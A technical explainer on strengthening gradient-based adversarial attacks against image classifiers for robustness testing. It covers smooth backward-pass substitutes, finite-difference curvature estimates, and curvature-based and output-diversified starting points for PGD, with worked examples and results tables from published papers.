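A ReLU unit passes the gradient back only if its input is positive. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, passes it back only to that value. The gradient therefore depends on which units are active and which values are largest at the current input, and a perturbation can change both. In Lee and Chandrakasan's small network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off and changed which value was largest in 20.60% of the pooling windows.

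The remedy is to keep the forward pass unchanged and use smooth substitutes for ReLU and max pooling in the backward pass. Softplus, log(1 + eᵃ), replaces ReLU. At an input of −0.1, ReLU has a slope of 0 and softplus has a slope of 0.475, so a unit whose input is just below zero still contributes to the gradient. The fifth root of the sum of fifth powers replaces max pooling. If a window holds the values 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, max pooling gives them slopes of 1, 0, 0 and 0, while the substitute gives about 0.68, 0.45, 0.04 and almost 0.

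The table shows the effect of both remedies on networks trained without explicit regularisation, with an L-infinity ε of 4/255. Each cell gives the percentage robust accuracy under FGSM, then PGD. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network and dataset | Plain attack | Second-class target | Smooth substitutes | Both |
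|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 28.66 / 6.26 | 9.93 / 0.10 | 26.92 / 6.11 | 6.89 / 0.07 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 21.90 / 0.02 | 11.34 / 0 | 15.87 / 0.02 | 5.94 / 0 |
| WideResNet-28, SVHN | 49.74 / 4.06 | 45.46 / 3.73 | 39.69 / 3.79 | 34.30 / 3.69 |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 11.32 / 7.94 | 7.44 / 4.10 | 11.30 / 7.98 | 7.44 / 4.22 |

The PGD comparison is fair because plain PGD had as many random starts as the corrected attack had attempts. FGSM has no random start, so part of its improvement may come from the extra attempts. Under PGD, the second-class target makes a large difference on two of the four networks, while the smooth substitutes change the result by less than 0.3 points on all four.

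PGD probably needs the substitutes less because each new gradient reflects the units that have switched so far. A finite-difference curvature estimate can also reflect units that switch between its two points. It doesn't help when the loss has vanished, because the difference between two zero gradients is zero.

Lee and Chandrakasan applied both remedies before measuring the weight-decay network's 7.11%. The drop at 100 steps is therefore good evidence that the short attack had too few steps.

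### Choosing the remedy

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the loss surface on about ten images before running the attack on all of them. Their order, adapted to a tester who is considering curvature, gives the following procedure:

1. Compute the gradient and the margin for ten correctly classified images. If gradients are zero or tiny and margins exceed about 15, the loss is too close to zero. Aim at the second most likely class.
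2. Compute the loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of each image, which takes only forward passes. If it differs from the original loss by 10% or more on average, the gradient is too noisy to follow. Averaging gradients over many nearby points helps but is expensive: Pintor and colleagues sampled 2,000 points to bring one such defence from 67% to 9%. Curvature estimates are unreliable here, because subtracting two noisy gradients leaves mostly noise.
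3. Run PGD on a few hundred images and plot robust accuracy against steps. If the curve is flat but high, try the smooth substitutes, a gradient-free attack and a much larger ε. If the substitutes or the gradient-free attack fool images that PGD could not, or PGD still fails at the larger ε, suspect gradient masking and change the loss or the backward pass.
4. If the curve is still falling at the planned number of steps, the attack has too few. More steps will fix this, and curvature may do so with fewer back-propagations. The possible saving depends on where the curve levels off: it is small if that happens after three steps, and much larger if it takes 100.

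## Estimating curvature from extra gradients

A curvature estimate can be worthwhile in an attack that needs 100 steps, as long as the estimate takes only a few back-propagations. Computing the full input Hessian H takes too many, but most curvature-based attacks need only the product of H with one or a few directions. Two ordinary gradients are enough to estimate each product.

### The finite-difference product

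Let g(x) be the gradient at the image x, let d be a direction of length 1, and let δ be a small step. A Taylor expansion of the gradient gives

g(x + δd) = g(x) + δHd + terms of order δ².

Subtracting g(x) and dividing by δ leaves

Hd ≈ [g(x + δd) − g(x)] / δ.

In the two-pixel example from the first section, the loss has gradient (1, 0.2), and its only non-zero second derivative is 4, along the second pixel. With d = (0.6, 0.8) and δ = 0.1, the image moves by (0.06, 0.08) and the gradient becomes (1, 0.52). Dividing the difference, (0, 0.32), by 0.1 gives (0, 3.2), which is exactly Hd because this loss is quadratic. For other smooth losses, the error is roughly proportional to δ.

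The estimate needs two back-propagations, one at x and one at x + δd. PGD already computes g(x) at every step, so one estimate at the attack's current point adds only one back-propagation, and k estimates at that point add k. Lee and Chandrakasan estimate curvature at the original image but start PGD from a different point, so both back-propagations are extra. A more accurate formula, [g(x + δd) − g(x − δd)] / (2δ), has an error of order δ², but it always needs two extra back-propagations because it does not use g(x).

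### Exact differentiation

Software can also compute the product Hd exactly. With d fixed, the derivative of the number g(x)·d with respect to input i is the sum of Hᵢⱼdⱼ over all j, which is entry i of Hd. The software therefore records the operations of the first backward pass, then back-propagates through them. This avoids choosing δ but takes more memory.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, compared the two methods in a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on others. Their attack looks for examples in flat regions by maximising L − λ‖g‖, where λ sets the strength of the penalty on long gradients. The gradient of ‖g‖ is Hg/‖g‖, so every step needs a Hessian-vector product. With v = −g/‖g‖ and a finite-difference step α, the gradient of the whole objective becomes a weighted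 average of two ordinary gradients:

(1 − λ/α) g(x) + (λ/α) g(x + αv).

They timed the attack on 1,000 images with an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The last column averages the success rates on the four other networks.

| Method | Time | Memory | Average transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.3 s | 1,631 MiB | 30.1% |
| Penalty, exact derivatives | 469.5 s | 7,887 MiB | 40.5% |
| Penalty, finite difference | 96.4 s | 1,631 MiB | 39.2% |

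The finite difference kept almost nine tenths of the gain in success, ran about five times faster than exact differentiation and used no extra memory. Judging by the running time of the plain attack, which computes one gradient per step, an exact Hessian-vector product took as long as about eight back-propagations, and a finite difference took slightly less than one. Ge and colleagues describe the exact version as optimising with the Hessian matrix, but the full matrix for a 299 × 299 colour image would fill about 290 gigabytes, so their software must have computed products instead.

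A factor of eight is more than the arithmetic requires, since an exact product takes only a few times as many operations as a gradient. Part of the gap probably comes from the software, and another implementation might be faster. Even so, a tester who uses exact products should time them before counting each as one or two back-propagations.

### Power iteration

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by H gives the direction of strongest curvature. This method, power iteration, starts from a unit vector d and repeatedly replaces it with Hd/‖Hd‖. The starting vector is a sum of H's eigenvectors, c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, and each multiplication by H multiplies every cᵢ by its eigenvalue λᵢ. After k rounds, the weight of vᵢ is proportional to cᵢλᵢᵏ, so the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value eventually dominates the sum.

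A single round from a random start may leave the estimate far from that eigenvector. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random unit vector typically has a component of 1/√3072, or about 0.018, along any one eigenvector. If the top eigenvalue is 10 and the other 3,071 are all 1, the cosine between the estimate and the top eigenvector is about 0.18 after one round (an angle of about 80 degrees), 0.87 after two and 0.998 after three.

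One round does better when most eigenvalues are close to zero. If only nine are non-zero, with values 10, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the typical cosine after one round is 0.84. Lee and Chandrakasan stop after one round from a random direction and call the result a rough approximation. Each further round requires one more back-propagation if the attack has stored g(x). The rounds cannot run in parallel because each uses the previous result.

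Starting from the gradient's direction is usually better than starting from a random one, and it needs no extra back-propagation because the finite difference uses g(x) anyway. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' undefended network, the gradient's cosine with the top eigenvector averages 0.43. Starting from that value, one round in the example with 3,071 eigenvalues of 1 gives a cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.18 from a random start. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also starts from the gradient in an attack that builds a Krylov subspace from repeated products, and cites the alignment between gradient and curvature as the reason.

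### Curvature in a ReLU network

*Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) models the difference between two logits. It drops the curvature term for ReLU networks, because the Hessian of the logits is zero almost everywhere, but keeps it for networks with smooth activations such as Swish. Cross-entropy has curvature even in ReLU networks, because it passes the logits through the softmax function, which is curved.

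Within one linear piece, the logits are z = Jx + b. J is the Jacobian, a constant matrix with one row per class and one column per input, and b is a constant. The cross-entropy loss for the correct class y can be rewritten as

L = −z_y + log Σ exp(zₖ).

Its derivative with respect to zₖ is pₖ, the probability of class k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. Let e be the vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

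g = Jᵀ(p − e).

As the image moves within the piece, J and e stay fixed and only p changes. The derivative of pᵢ with respect to zⱼ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when i = j and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise, and diag(p) − ppᵀ collects these values in one matrix. Applying the chain rule again gives

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

This Hessian never has negative curvature. Let a = Jd, the rates at which the logits change as the image moves along d. Then

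d·Hd = Σ pₖaₖ² − (Σ pₖaₖ)²,

which is the variance of aₖ when k is a class drawn at random with probabilities p. A variance cannot be negative, so the loss never bends downwards inside a piece. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, a method for estimating curvature in ReLU networks, credit a proof of this to Singla and colleagues.

The same formula limits the rank of H, the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so diag(p) − ppᵀ multiplied by a vector of ones gives zero. With C classes, this matrix therefore has rank at most C − 1, and multiplying it by J and its transpose cannot raise the rank. Within a piece, the loss curves along at most 9 of 3,072 independent directions for CIFAR-10 and at most 999 of 150,528 for ImageNet.

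Curvature also vanishes as the network becomes certain, because the variance goes to zero when one class has nearly all the probability. With two classes, the formula reduces to

H = p(1 − p) wwᵀ,

where p is the probability of the correct class and w is the gradient of the difference between the logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classes are equally likely, 0.0099 at 99% certainty, and about 7 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 18.73, the average that Lee and Chandrakasan found where FGSM failed.

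Targeting the second most likely class restores a vanished gradient but not the curvature, because the label enters the loss only through the linear term −z_y and the second derivatives therefore have the same size for every label. Dividing the logits by ten does increase the curvature. At a margin of 18.73, it raises the factor from 7 × 10⁻⁹ to about 0.001, even after accounting for the smaller slopes of the rescaled logits.

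With two classes, the gradient is a multiple of w, so curvature is strongest along the gradient. Within a linear piece, a curvature estimate therefore gives the attacker the rate at which the slope changes, but no new direction. The estimate can give a new direction only if at least three classes have appreciable probability or if it extends into other linear pieces.

Curvature at the original image can also be a poor guide to the curvature on the way to misclassification. Suppose there are only two classes and an attack reduces the margin from 7.2 to zero. The factor p(1 − p) rises from about 0.00075 to 0.25, a more than 300-fold increase. An attack that plans its whole path from the Hessian at the start would badly underestimate how sharply the loss bends later.

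Exact differentiation measures only the curvature inside the piece containing x, because a ReLU's slope is constant on each side of zero. A finite difference also includes any jumps in the gradient between x and x + δd. These jumps can be positive or negative, so the estimate can show downward curvature that the formula for H excludes. Different directions also cross different boundaries, so the estimate is no longer equivalent to multiplication by a fixed matrix. Power iteration can still work, but the eigenvector argument then holds only approximately.

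### Choosing the step δ

If δ is too small, rounding errors exceed the true difference between the two gradients. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, stores numbers to about seven significant digits, so it represents pixel values between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding in the network's sums adds further error to the gradients. Because the difference is divided by δ, reducing δ tenfold makes the rounding error in the product ten times larger.

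The table gives rough figures for a CIFAR-10 image, assuming that rounding changes the difference between the gradients by a millionth of the gradient's length, that the top eigenvalue is numerically equal to that length, and that the other eigenvalues are negligible.

| δ | Typical change per pixel value | Error if d is the top eigenvector | Error if d is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% | over 5,000% |
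| 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% | about 550% |
| 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | about 5.5% |
| 10⁻² | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% | about 0.6% |
| 10⁻¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 0.001% | about 0.06% |

Random directions need a larger step because they mostly point where the loss is flat, so the gradient barely changes. With a step of 10⁻⁶, a typical pixel value between 0.5 and 1 stays the same because the step would move it by less than half the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers.

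Qian and colleagues tested the step size on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using ResNet-18 networks trained in three ways. Their attack worked best with a step of less than 10⁻⁵ and was clearly weaker above 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻², most of the images it produced were not adversarial. They recommend a step of at most 10⁻⁵.

They compute the second gradient at x + ηg without scaling g to length 1, so the image moves by η‖g‖, and their step η is not the δ in the table. With η = 10⁻⁵ and the average gradient lengths in Lee and Chandrakasan's small network, the image would move by about 2 × 10⁻⁵ where FGSM succeeded and 3 × 10⁻⁷ where it failed. In single precision, the larger move is usable if the loss is strongly curved along the gradient, but the smaller one is too small to change most pixel values. Double precision, with about sixteen digits, can handle both, but it is much slower on many graphics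 cards.

The failure at η = 10⁻² is harder to explain by the first product alone. With a gradient of length 1, the image would move by only 0.01, while the attack's L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to 0.88 on MNIST. The cause may be that the vectors aren't scaled. The second product uses a gradient at x + ηHg, and Hg can be much longer than g. If the curvature along g were 100, the second product would move the image by 1 at η = 10⁻², which is farther than the attack can move it, but by only 0.001 at η = 10⁻⁵. If so, scaling each direction to length 1 would make much larger steps usable.

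Good results at a tiny step also don't prove that the products were accurate, because the experiment measures the attack's success, not their accuracy. The attack starts from the gradient direction, so it might still succeed by moving roughly along the gradient even if rounding destroyed the curvature information.

For a smooth loss, the finite difference equals the average of Hd over the segment from x to x + δd, so a large δ includes curvature farther from x. This average is more useful than the curvature at x if the attack's next move is about as long as the segment. If the segment is much longer than the move, the estimate includes curvature beyond the point where the move ends. In a ReLU network, a longer segment usually crosses more boundaries between linear regions, and the estimate combines the gradient jumps at those boundaries with the softmax curvature.

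Ge and colleagues set δ to their attack's step size, 1.6/255 or about 0.006, along a direction of L2 length 1. Their pseudocode instead divides by the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Taken literally, the pseudocode would change each pixel value by about 2 × 10⁻⁸ on average, near the limit of single precision. For a CIFAR-10 classifier in single precision, a reasonable first range for δ is 0.001 to 0.1, with d scaled to length 1.

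A tester can check the choice of δ on ten images by computing the product again with half the step, which takes one more back-propagation per image. If the two results point in nearly the same direction, δ is probably suitable. If they differ, trying a larger step can help identify the cause. If the disagreement shrinks, rounding was probably the problem. If it grows, the segment is probably crossing too many pieces.

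### Averaging over a neighbourhood

A finite difference samples the network along one line. Torop and colleagues instead average over random points around the input. They replace a network output f(x) with a smoothed version h(x), the average of f(x + u) over random displacements u whose entries each come from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

Averaging the Hessians at the sampled points would not work for a logit, because nearly all of them are zero. But the average gradient does change as the cloud moves. Let g now be the gradient of f, and let q be the density of the Gaussian. The gradient of h at x is the integral of g(z)q(z − x) over all points z. Only q depends on x, and its derivative with respect to x is q(z − x)(z − x)/σ². Differentiating under the integral therefore gives

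Hessian of h at x = average of u g(x + u)ᵀ / σ².

The right-hand side needs only gradients, but it still captures the kink in a ReLU. For a single ReLU with its input at zero, the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and the formula gives a curvature of about 0.4/σ. The estimated curvature of the same kink therefore decreases as σ increases.

In practice, Torop and colleagues average over a finite sample, then average the matrix with its transpose to make it symmetric. They found that including −u with every u can speed up convergence. Each pair contributes u[g(x + u) − g(x − u)]ᵀ / 2σ², which contains a central finite difference along a random direction.

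The SmoothHess paper tests the method on a toy problem with two inputs, training a ReLU network to reproduce Kx₁x₂ with a different K in each quadrant: 5, 3, 12 and −10. At the origin, a symmetric average of the mixed second derivative should be 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at every smoothing level except the very smallest. The usual alternative, replacing each ReLU with softplus and differentiating twice, almost never gave that value, because softplus smooths each unit separately and the combined effect on the output need not be symmetric.

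They also used the estimates to attack networks. Each attack builds a linear or quadratic model of the probability of the predicted class, then moves once, to the point within the L2 limit where the modelled probability is lowest. For the quadratic models, they kept only the largest eigenvalues to make the problem manageable. The table gives the percentage of 200 CIFAR-10 images whose predicted class did not change under attack.

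| Information in the model | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.4 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 69.0 | 51.5 | 34.0 | 21.5 |
| Softplus gradient | 66.5 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 8.5 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 64.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| Smoothed gradient | 65.0 | 42.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Smoothed gradient and Hessian | 62.5 | 38.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |

At a limit of 0.4, smoothing the gradient lowered the survival rate by 17 points, and adding the smoothed Hessian lowered it by only 2 more points (four images). At the largest limit, the Hessian made the attack worse. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network is too complex over such a distance for a quadratic model to help.

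The small gain is surprising because the Hessian made the local model far more accurate. For CIFAR-10 logits, adding the Hessian to the smoothed gradient cut the average squared error by a factor of 13 within a radius of 0.25 and by a factor of 4 within a radius of 1. These errors were averaged over random points, whereas an attack depends on the network's behaviour in the most damaging direction. The attack also targeted a probability instead of a logit, so its gain is not directly comparable with the reduction in error.

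The number of gradients is a bigger obstacle for a tester who must limit back-propagations. The number of samples that suffices for Torop and colleagues' guarantee grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved. The bound also contains constants that depend on the network and on σ. If these were all 1, the bound would require about 13,000 gradients to keep the error below 1 with 95% probability on a CIFAR-10 image, whereas AutoAttack uses 1,900 back-propagations on an image that survives. The bound may be far above what the method needs in practice, but it gives no reason to expect a saving.

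Memory and arithmetic also grow with the square of the number of inputs, because each sample adds a full matrix. Torop and colleagues suggest using a power method to estimate only the top eigenvectors. The product of the smoothed Hessian and a direction v is the average of (u·v) g(x + u) / σ², which can be computed without forming a matrix. This average still needs many gradients because the individual samples are noisy.

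PGD makes better use of a small number of gradients. Five PGD steps reduced the robust accuracy of Lee and Chandrakasan's unregularised CIFAR-10 network to 0.12% at an L2 limit of 0.5, whereas the quadratic SmoothHess attack left 15% of predictions unchanged at a limit of 0.4. The attacks were tested on different networks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that using one or two finite differences followed by ordinary PGD steps is the better approach.

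## Choosing the starting point from curvature

The simplest way to use a finite difference is to take two gradients before the attack's first step, use them to choose the starting point, and then run ordinary PGD. The starting point matters because PGD follows only the local gradient. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) points out that the direction in which cross-entropy rises fastest at the original image may not lead to the best perturbation. It also notes that random starts, the usual remedy, help only over many restarts. Lee and Chandrakasan propose two methods, PGD + Eigen and PGD + BFGS, that instead use curvature to look for a better start within a single run.

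### PGD + Eigen

PGD + Eigen starts the attack along an estimate of the top eigenvector of the input Hessian H. For an L2 limit of ε, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random direction d and scale it to length 1.
2. Estimate Hd by a finite difference, from the gradient g at the image x and a second gradient at x + δd.
3. Scale Hd to length 1 and call the result u. This completes a single round of power iteration.
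4. Start PGD at x + εu and spend the remaining back-propagations on ordinary steps.

This starting point is easiest to justify when the gradient at x is zero. The quadratic approximation of the loss then reduces to its curvature term, ½ d·Hd, and the best perturbation is ε times the top eigenvector. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) based an earlier attack on this argument, on the grounds that gradients at the original image help little against adversarially trained networks. Lee and Chandrakasan use the eigenvector even when the gradient is not zero, because they observed that PGD succeeds from starts where the gradient grows quickly.

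If u is a good estimate of the eigenvector, so is −u, and the random draw of d decides which one the attack uses. Under the quadratic approximation, the loss rises more along whichever of the two has a positive dot product with g. The published procedure doesn't check this, although the attack has already computed g and would need only one dot product to pick the better sign.

The L-infinity version needs a different scale. A typical entry of a unit vector for a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.018, so a start at x + εu would change most pixel values by only 2% of the limit. Lee and Chandrakasan use the perturbation

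clip(√(n/π) · εu, −ε, ε),

where n is the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 the factor √(n/π) is about 31, which brings a typical entry to 0.56ε. If the entries of u follow a bell curve, the clip affects about 8% of them.

They give no reason for this factor, and it may not be the best choice. Starting at ε · sign(u), which changes every pixel value by the full limit, would move about 1.5 times as far along u under the same assumption, so the curvature along u would raise the loss by more than twice as much.

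### PGD + BFGS

BFGS (Broyden-Fletcher-Goldfarb-Shanno) is a quasi-Newton method that builds an approximate inverse Hessian B from pairs of vectors, each consisting of a step s and the resulting change y in the gradient. Since y is approximately Hs, where H is the Hessian, the inverse Hessian maps y approximately to s, and BFGS chooses B so that By = s exactly. An ordinary BFGS optimiser updates B after every step and uses a line search to choose the step length.

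Lee and Chandrakasan make one update, starting from the identity matrix I, and skip the line search:

1. Draw a random direction and scale it to a small length δ. This is s.
2. Compute the gradient g at x and a second gradient at x + s. Their difference is y.
3. With ρ = y·s, form B = (I − s yᵀ/ρ)(I − y sᵀ/ρ) + s sᵀ/ρ.
4. Compute Bg, scale it to length ε, and start PGD at x plus the result.

This also takes two back-propagations. Lee and Chandrakasan warn that it needs much more memory than PGD + Eigen, because B has one row and one column per input value, and that the tester may have to reduce the batch size. At four bytes per entry, B takes about 38 megabytes for one CIFAR-10 image and 4.8 gigabytes for a batch of 128.

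The attack can avoid this cost, because it needs only the product Bg and never B itself. Multiplying g by the factors of B from right to left gives

a = (s·g)/ρ

q = g − a y

b = (y·q)/ρ

Bg = q + (a − b) s.

The calculation takes three dot products (y·s, s·g and y·q) and stores three vectors, g, s and y. For a CIFAR-10 image, these vectors take up 37 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the space needed for B. The result is the same as with B, apart from rounding. Limited-memory BFGS, a standard variant for large problems, applies the same method with several pairs of s and y.

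The division by ρ is a more serious weakness. ρ measures the curvature along the random direction s, and BFGS relies on ρ being positive. If the loss is almost flat along s, ρ is close to zero, and rounding errors in y can change the result completely. If the finite difference shows downward curvature, ρ is negative, and Bg may point downhill. Optimisers that use BFGS normally guard against both cases, for example by skipping or modifying the update. A tester could fall back on the gradient direction when ρ is too small.

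### The test with five back-propagations

Lee and Chandrakasan tried both starts on the CIFAR-10 network trained with growing weight decay. This network looks robust to short attacks but not to long ones. The L2 limit was 0.5, and every attack had five back-propagations. Plain PGD used all five for steps from a random start, while the other two attacks each used two to choose the start and three for steps.

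| Attack | Robust accuracy | Images left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, five steps | 7.11% | 711 |
| Eigen start, three steps | 4.82% | 482 |
| BFGS start, three steps | 3.60% | 360 |

Compared with plain PGD, the Eigen start reduced the number of images that survived the attack by about a third, and the BFGS start reduced it by about half. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each percentage is at most 0.26 points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the differences.

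The BFGS start saves only about three back-propagations out of eight, assuming that plain PGD's robust accuracy falls by the same proportion each time the number of steps doubles, from 7.11% at five steps to below 0.1% at 100. Plain PGD would then reach 4.82% after six or seven steps and 3.60% after about eight. With the BFGS start, the five-gradient attack still fails on at least 350 images that a longer attack would fool, so neither start makes a five-gradient attack a reliable measure of robustness.

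The result is for a single network, chosen because short attacks fail on it. Lee and Chandrakasan used curvature-based starts on other networks, but mostly together with their other remedies, so those figures don't isolate the effect of the start. They made Eigen the default in these experiments, although BFGS did better in the five-gradient test. They caution that on some networks another random start can help more than applying one of their remedies.

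Lee and Chandrakasan don't report how close u came to the true top eigenvector or how the results depend on PGD's step size. They also don't compare their starts with the most obvious low-compute alternative, which is to start at the full perturbation limit in the direction of the gradient. *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2020) recommends that point for starting an iterative search on the quadratic approximation. It maximizes the gradient term and, because the gradient and curvature are aligned, probably raises the curvature term a lot too. Finding it takes one back-propagation, which would leave four for PGD.

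Adversarial examples from an Eigen start also transfer poorly to other networks. Lee and Chandrakasan made examples on one WideResNet-28 and tested them on others they had trained with different regularisation. Adding the Eigen start changed the other networks' robust accuracy by less than one point. With the weight-decay network as the source, it added an average of 0.88 points to the 2.90-point gain from the remedies for vanishing loss and for units that switch on and off. A tester who cannot compute gradients on the target network therefore has little reason to use this start.

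### A two-pixel illustration

A made-up loss over two pixels shows how differently the starts can behave. Let the gradient at the image be g = (1, 0.1), and let the second derivatives be 0.2 along the first pixel and 10 along the second, with no interaction. The loss then rises by

d₁ + 0.1d₂ + 0.1d₁² + 5d₂²

for a perturbation (d₁, d₂). With an L2 limit of 0.5, the best perturbation is about (0.10, 0.49), which raises the loss by 1.35. The slope at the image is ten times steeper along the first pixel, so the gradient alone points almost at right angles to this solution.

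PGD with a step size of 0.25 first moves from the original image to (0.249, 0.025). The gradient there is (1.05, 0.35), and the next step reaches (0.486, 0.104), just inside the edge of the allowed region. Three more steps follow that edge through (0.459, 0.197) and (0.404, 0.294) to (0.339, 0.368).

For the Eigen start, suppose the random direction d is (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying it by the matrix of second derivatives, H, gives Hd = (0.16, 6). Scaled to length 0.5, this becomes (0.013, 0.500), which is already close to the best perturbation.

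The BFGS start uses the same direction. The loss is quadratic, so δ cancels out, and the calculation can use s = (0.8, 0.6) and y = (0.16, 6):

ρ = 0.16 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.6 = 3.728

a = (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1)/3.728 = 0.231

q = (1, 0.1) − 0.231 × (0.16, 6) = (0.963, −1.284)

b = (0.16 × 0.963 − 6 × 1.284)/3.728 = −2.025

Bg = (0.963, −1.284) + 2.256 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.768, 0.070).

Scaled to length 0.5, the starting point is (0.500, 0.013), which lies almost exactly along the wrong pixel's axis. The table shows the rise in loss as each attack uses its five gradients.

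| Back-propagations used | PGD from the image | Eigen start | BFGS start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.31 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.35 | 0.69 |

The Eigen start reaches a higher loss before its first PGD step than plain PGD does after five steps. The BFGS start followed by three PGD steps uses five gradients and ends at 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 that plain PGD reaches with three.

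The gradient's length at each start explains much of the difference. It is 1.0 at the original image, 1.1 at the BFGS start and 5.2 at the Eigen start. These lengths fit Lee and Chandrakasan's observation about successful starts, even though the curvature of a quadratic loss is the same everywhere. Moving along a strongly curved direction makes the gradient longer and turns it towards that direction, so PGD continues the right way.

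Two changes to the illustration narrow the Eigen start's lead. If the random direction is (0.8, −0.6), the start lands on the opposite side, at (0.013, −0.500), and the rise is only 1.25 after three steps. Checking the sign against g would prevent this. Doubling the step size to 0.5 increases plain PGD's rise to 1.28 after five steps. In this example, a better step size achieves most of the curvature estimate's gain without extra gradients.

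### Why an inverse Hessian is an odd choice here

Optimisers use the inverse Hessian to find a minimum of the loss. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian divides each component by the curvature in that direction, so the move is shorter where the loss curves sharply upwards and the minimum is close. In the example, this multiplies the first component by 5 and the second by 0.1.

An attack has the opposite aim. It wants the highest loss within the limit, and upward curvature makes a long move more rewarding. At the best perturbation on the edge of the allowed region, the gradient g + Hd must point straight outwards, which means that

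g + Hd = μd

for some number μ. When the top eigenvalue is positive, the highest point has a μ at least as large as that eigenvalue. In the usual case where μ is strictly larger, the component of d along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ equals the gradient's component divided by μ − λ. In the example μ is about 10.2, so the best perturbation multiplies the first component by 0.1 and the second by 4.9. The inverse Hessian has these priorities almost exactly reversed.

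Results on real networks are consistent with this but not conclusive. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) tested second-order attacks based on an approximate Newton method, which also relies on the inverse Hessian. These attacks did well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they were mostly weaker than variants of the gradient attack. The paper gives two other possible reasons. The input Hessian's low rank causes numerical problems when solving for the inverse, and maximising the loss is not the same as moving towards the decision boundary.

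Lee and Chandrakasan's rationale is to start where the gradient changes quickly. It therefore supports PGD + Eigen but not PGD + BFGS, even though PGD + BFGS did better in their test (3.60% against 4.82%).

One possible explanation is that a single BFGS update with a random direction hardly resembles the inverse Hessian in 3,072 dimensions. The formula for Bg combines the gradient g, the gradient change y and the random direction s, and the eigenvalues determine which of them dominates. Take the two sets of eigenvalues used earlier to test power iteration, and give the gradient a cosine of 0.43 with the top eigenvector:

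- If one eigenvalue is 10 and the other 3,071 are all 1, Bg typically lies within about five degrees of the gradient. The BFGS start is then very nearly a gradient start.
- If only nine eigenvalues are non-zero (10, 5, 3, 2 and five of 1), ρ is tiny, and the part of Bg along s is typically around ten times as long as the gradient. The BFGS start is then close to a random start.

A random start followed by three steps should do worse than a random start followed by five, but the BFGS attack did much better, so the result fits the gradient-like case better. If so, the attack's advantage came largely from starting with a full-length gradient step, and the curvature estimate contributed little. A gradient start followed by four ordinary steps would test this with the same number of back-propagations. In the two-pixel example, this attack reaches 1.08, hardly better than plain PGD, but we can't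 tell from two pixels what would happen on the weight-decay network.

### Starts that use no curvature

An attack can also use two back-propagations to choose a starting point based on information from the network, without estimating curvature. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) noted in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* that random changes to the pixels barely change the class scores, so PGD tends to reach similar results from different random starts. Their output-diversified initialisation (ODI) instead produces starting points with different class scores.

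ODI draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. It then starts at a random point within the limit and takes two steps that increase the weighted sum of the class scores, w·z. In L-infinity, each step moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, then projects the result back within the limit. Ordinary PGD starts from the resulting point, and each restart draws new weights.

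ODI starts are more varied than random starts. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the scores at two starts was 6.41 with ODI and 0.38 with random starts. Two steps of ordinary PGD gave only 0.43, so the variety comes from the random weights rather than the extra steps.

Tashiro and colleagues also tested ODI without increasing the total number of steps, by replacing two PGD steps in each run with the two ODI steps. All the networks were adversarially trained, and every attack made 20 runs under the L-infinity norm.

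| Dataset | Back-propagations per run | Robust accuracy, random starts | Robust accuracy, ODI starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is 1.61 points, with a spread of 0.02 points over three trials. On six other published defences, ODI lowered robust accuracy by between 0.84 and 16.97 points compared with random starts. For the defence with the largest drop, the 20 random starts lowered accuracy from 59.69% to 56.49%, and the ODI starts lowered it to 39.52%.

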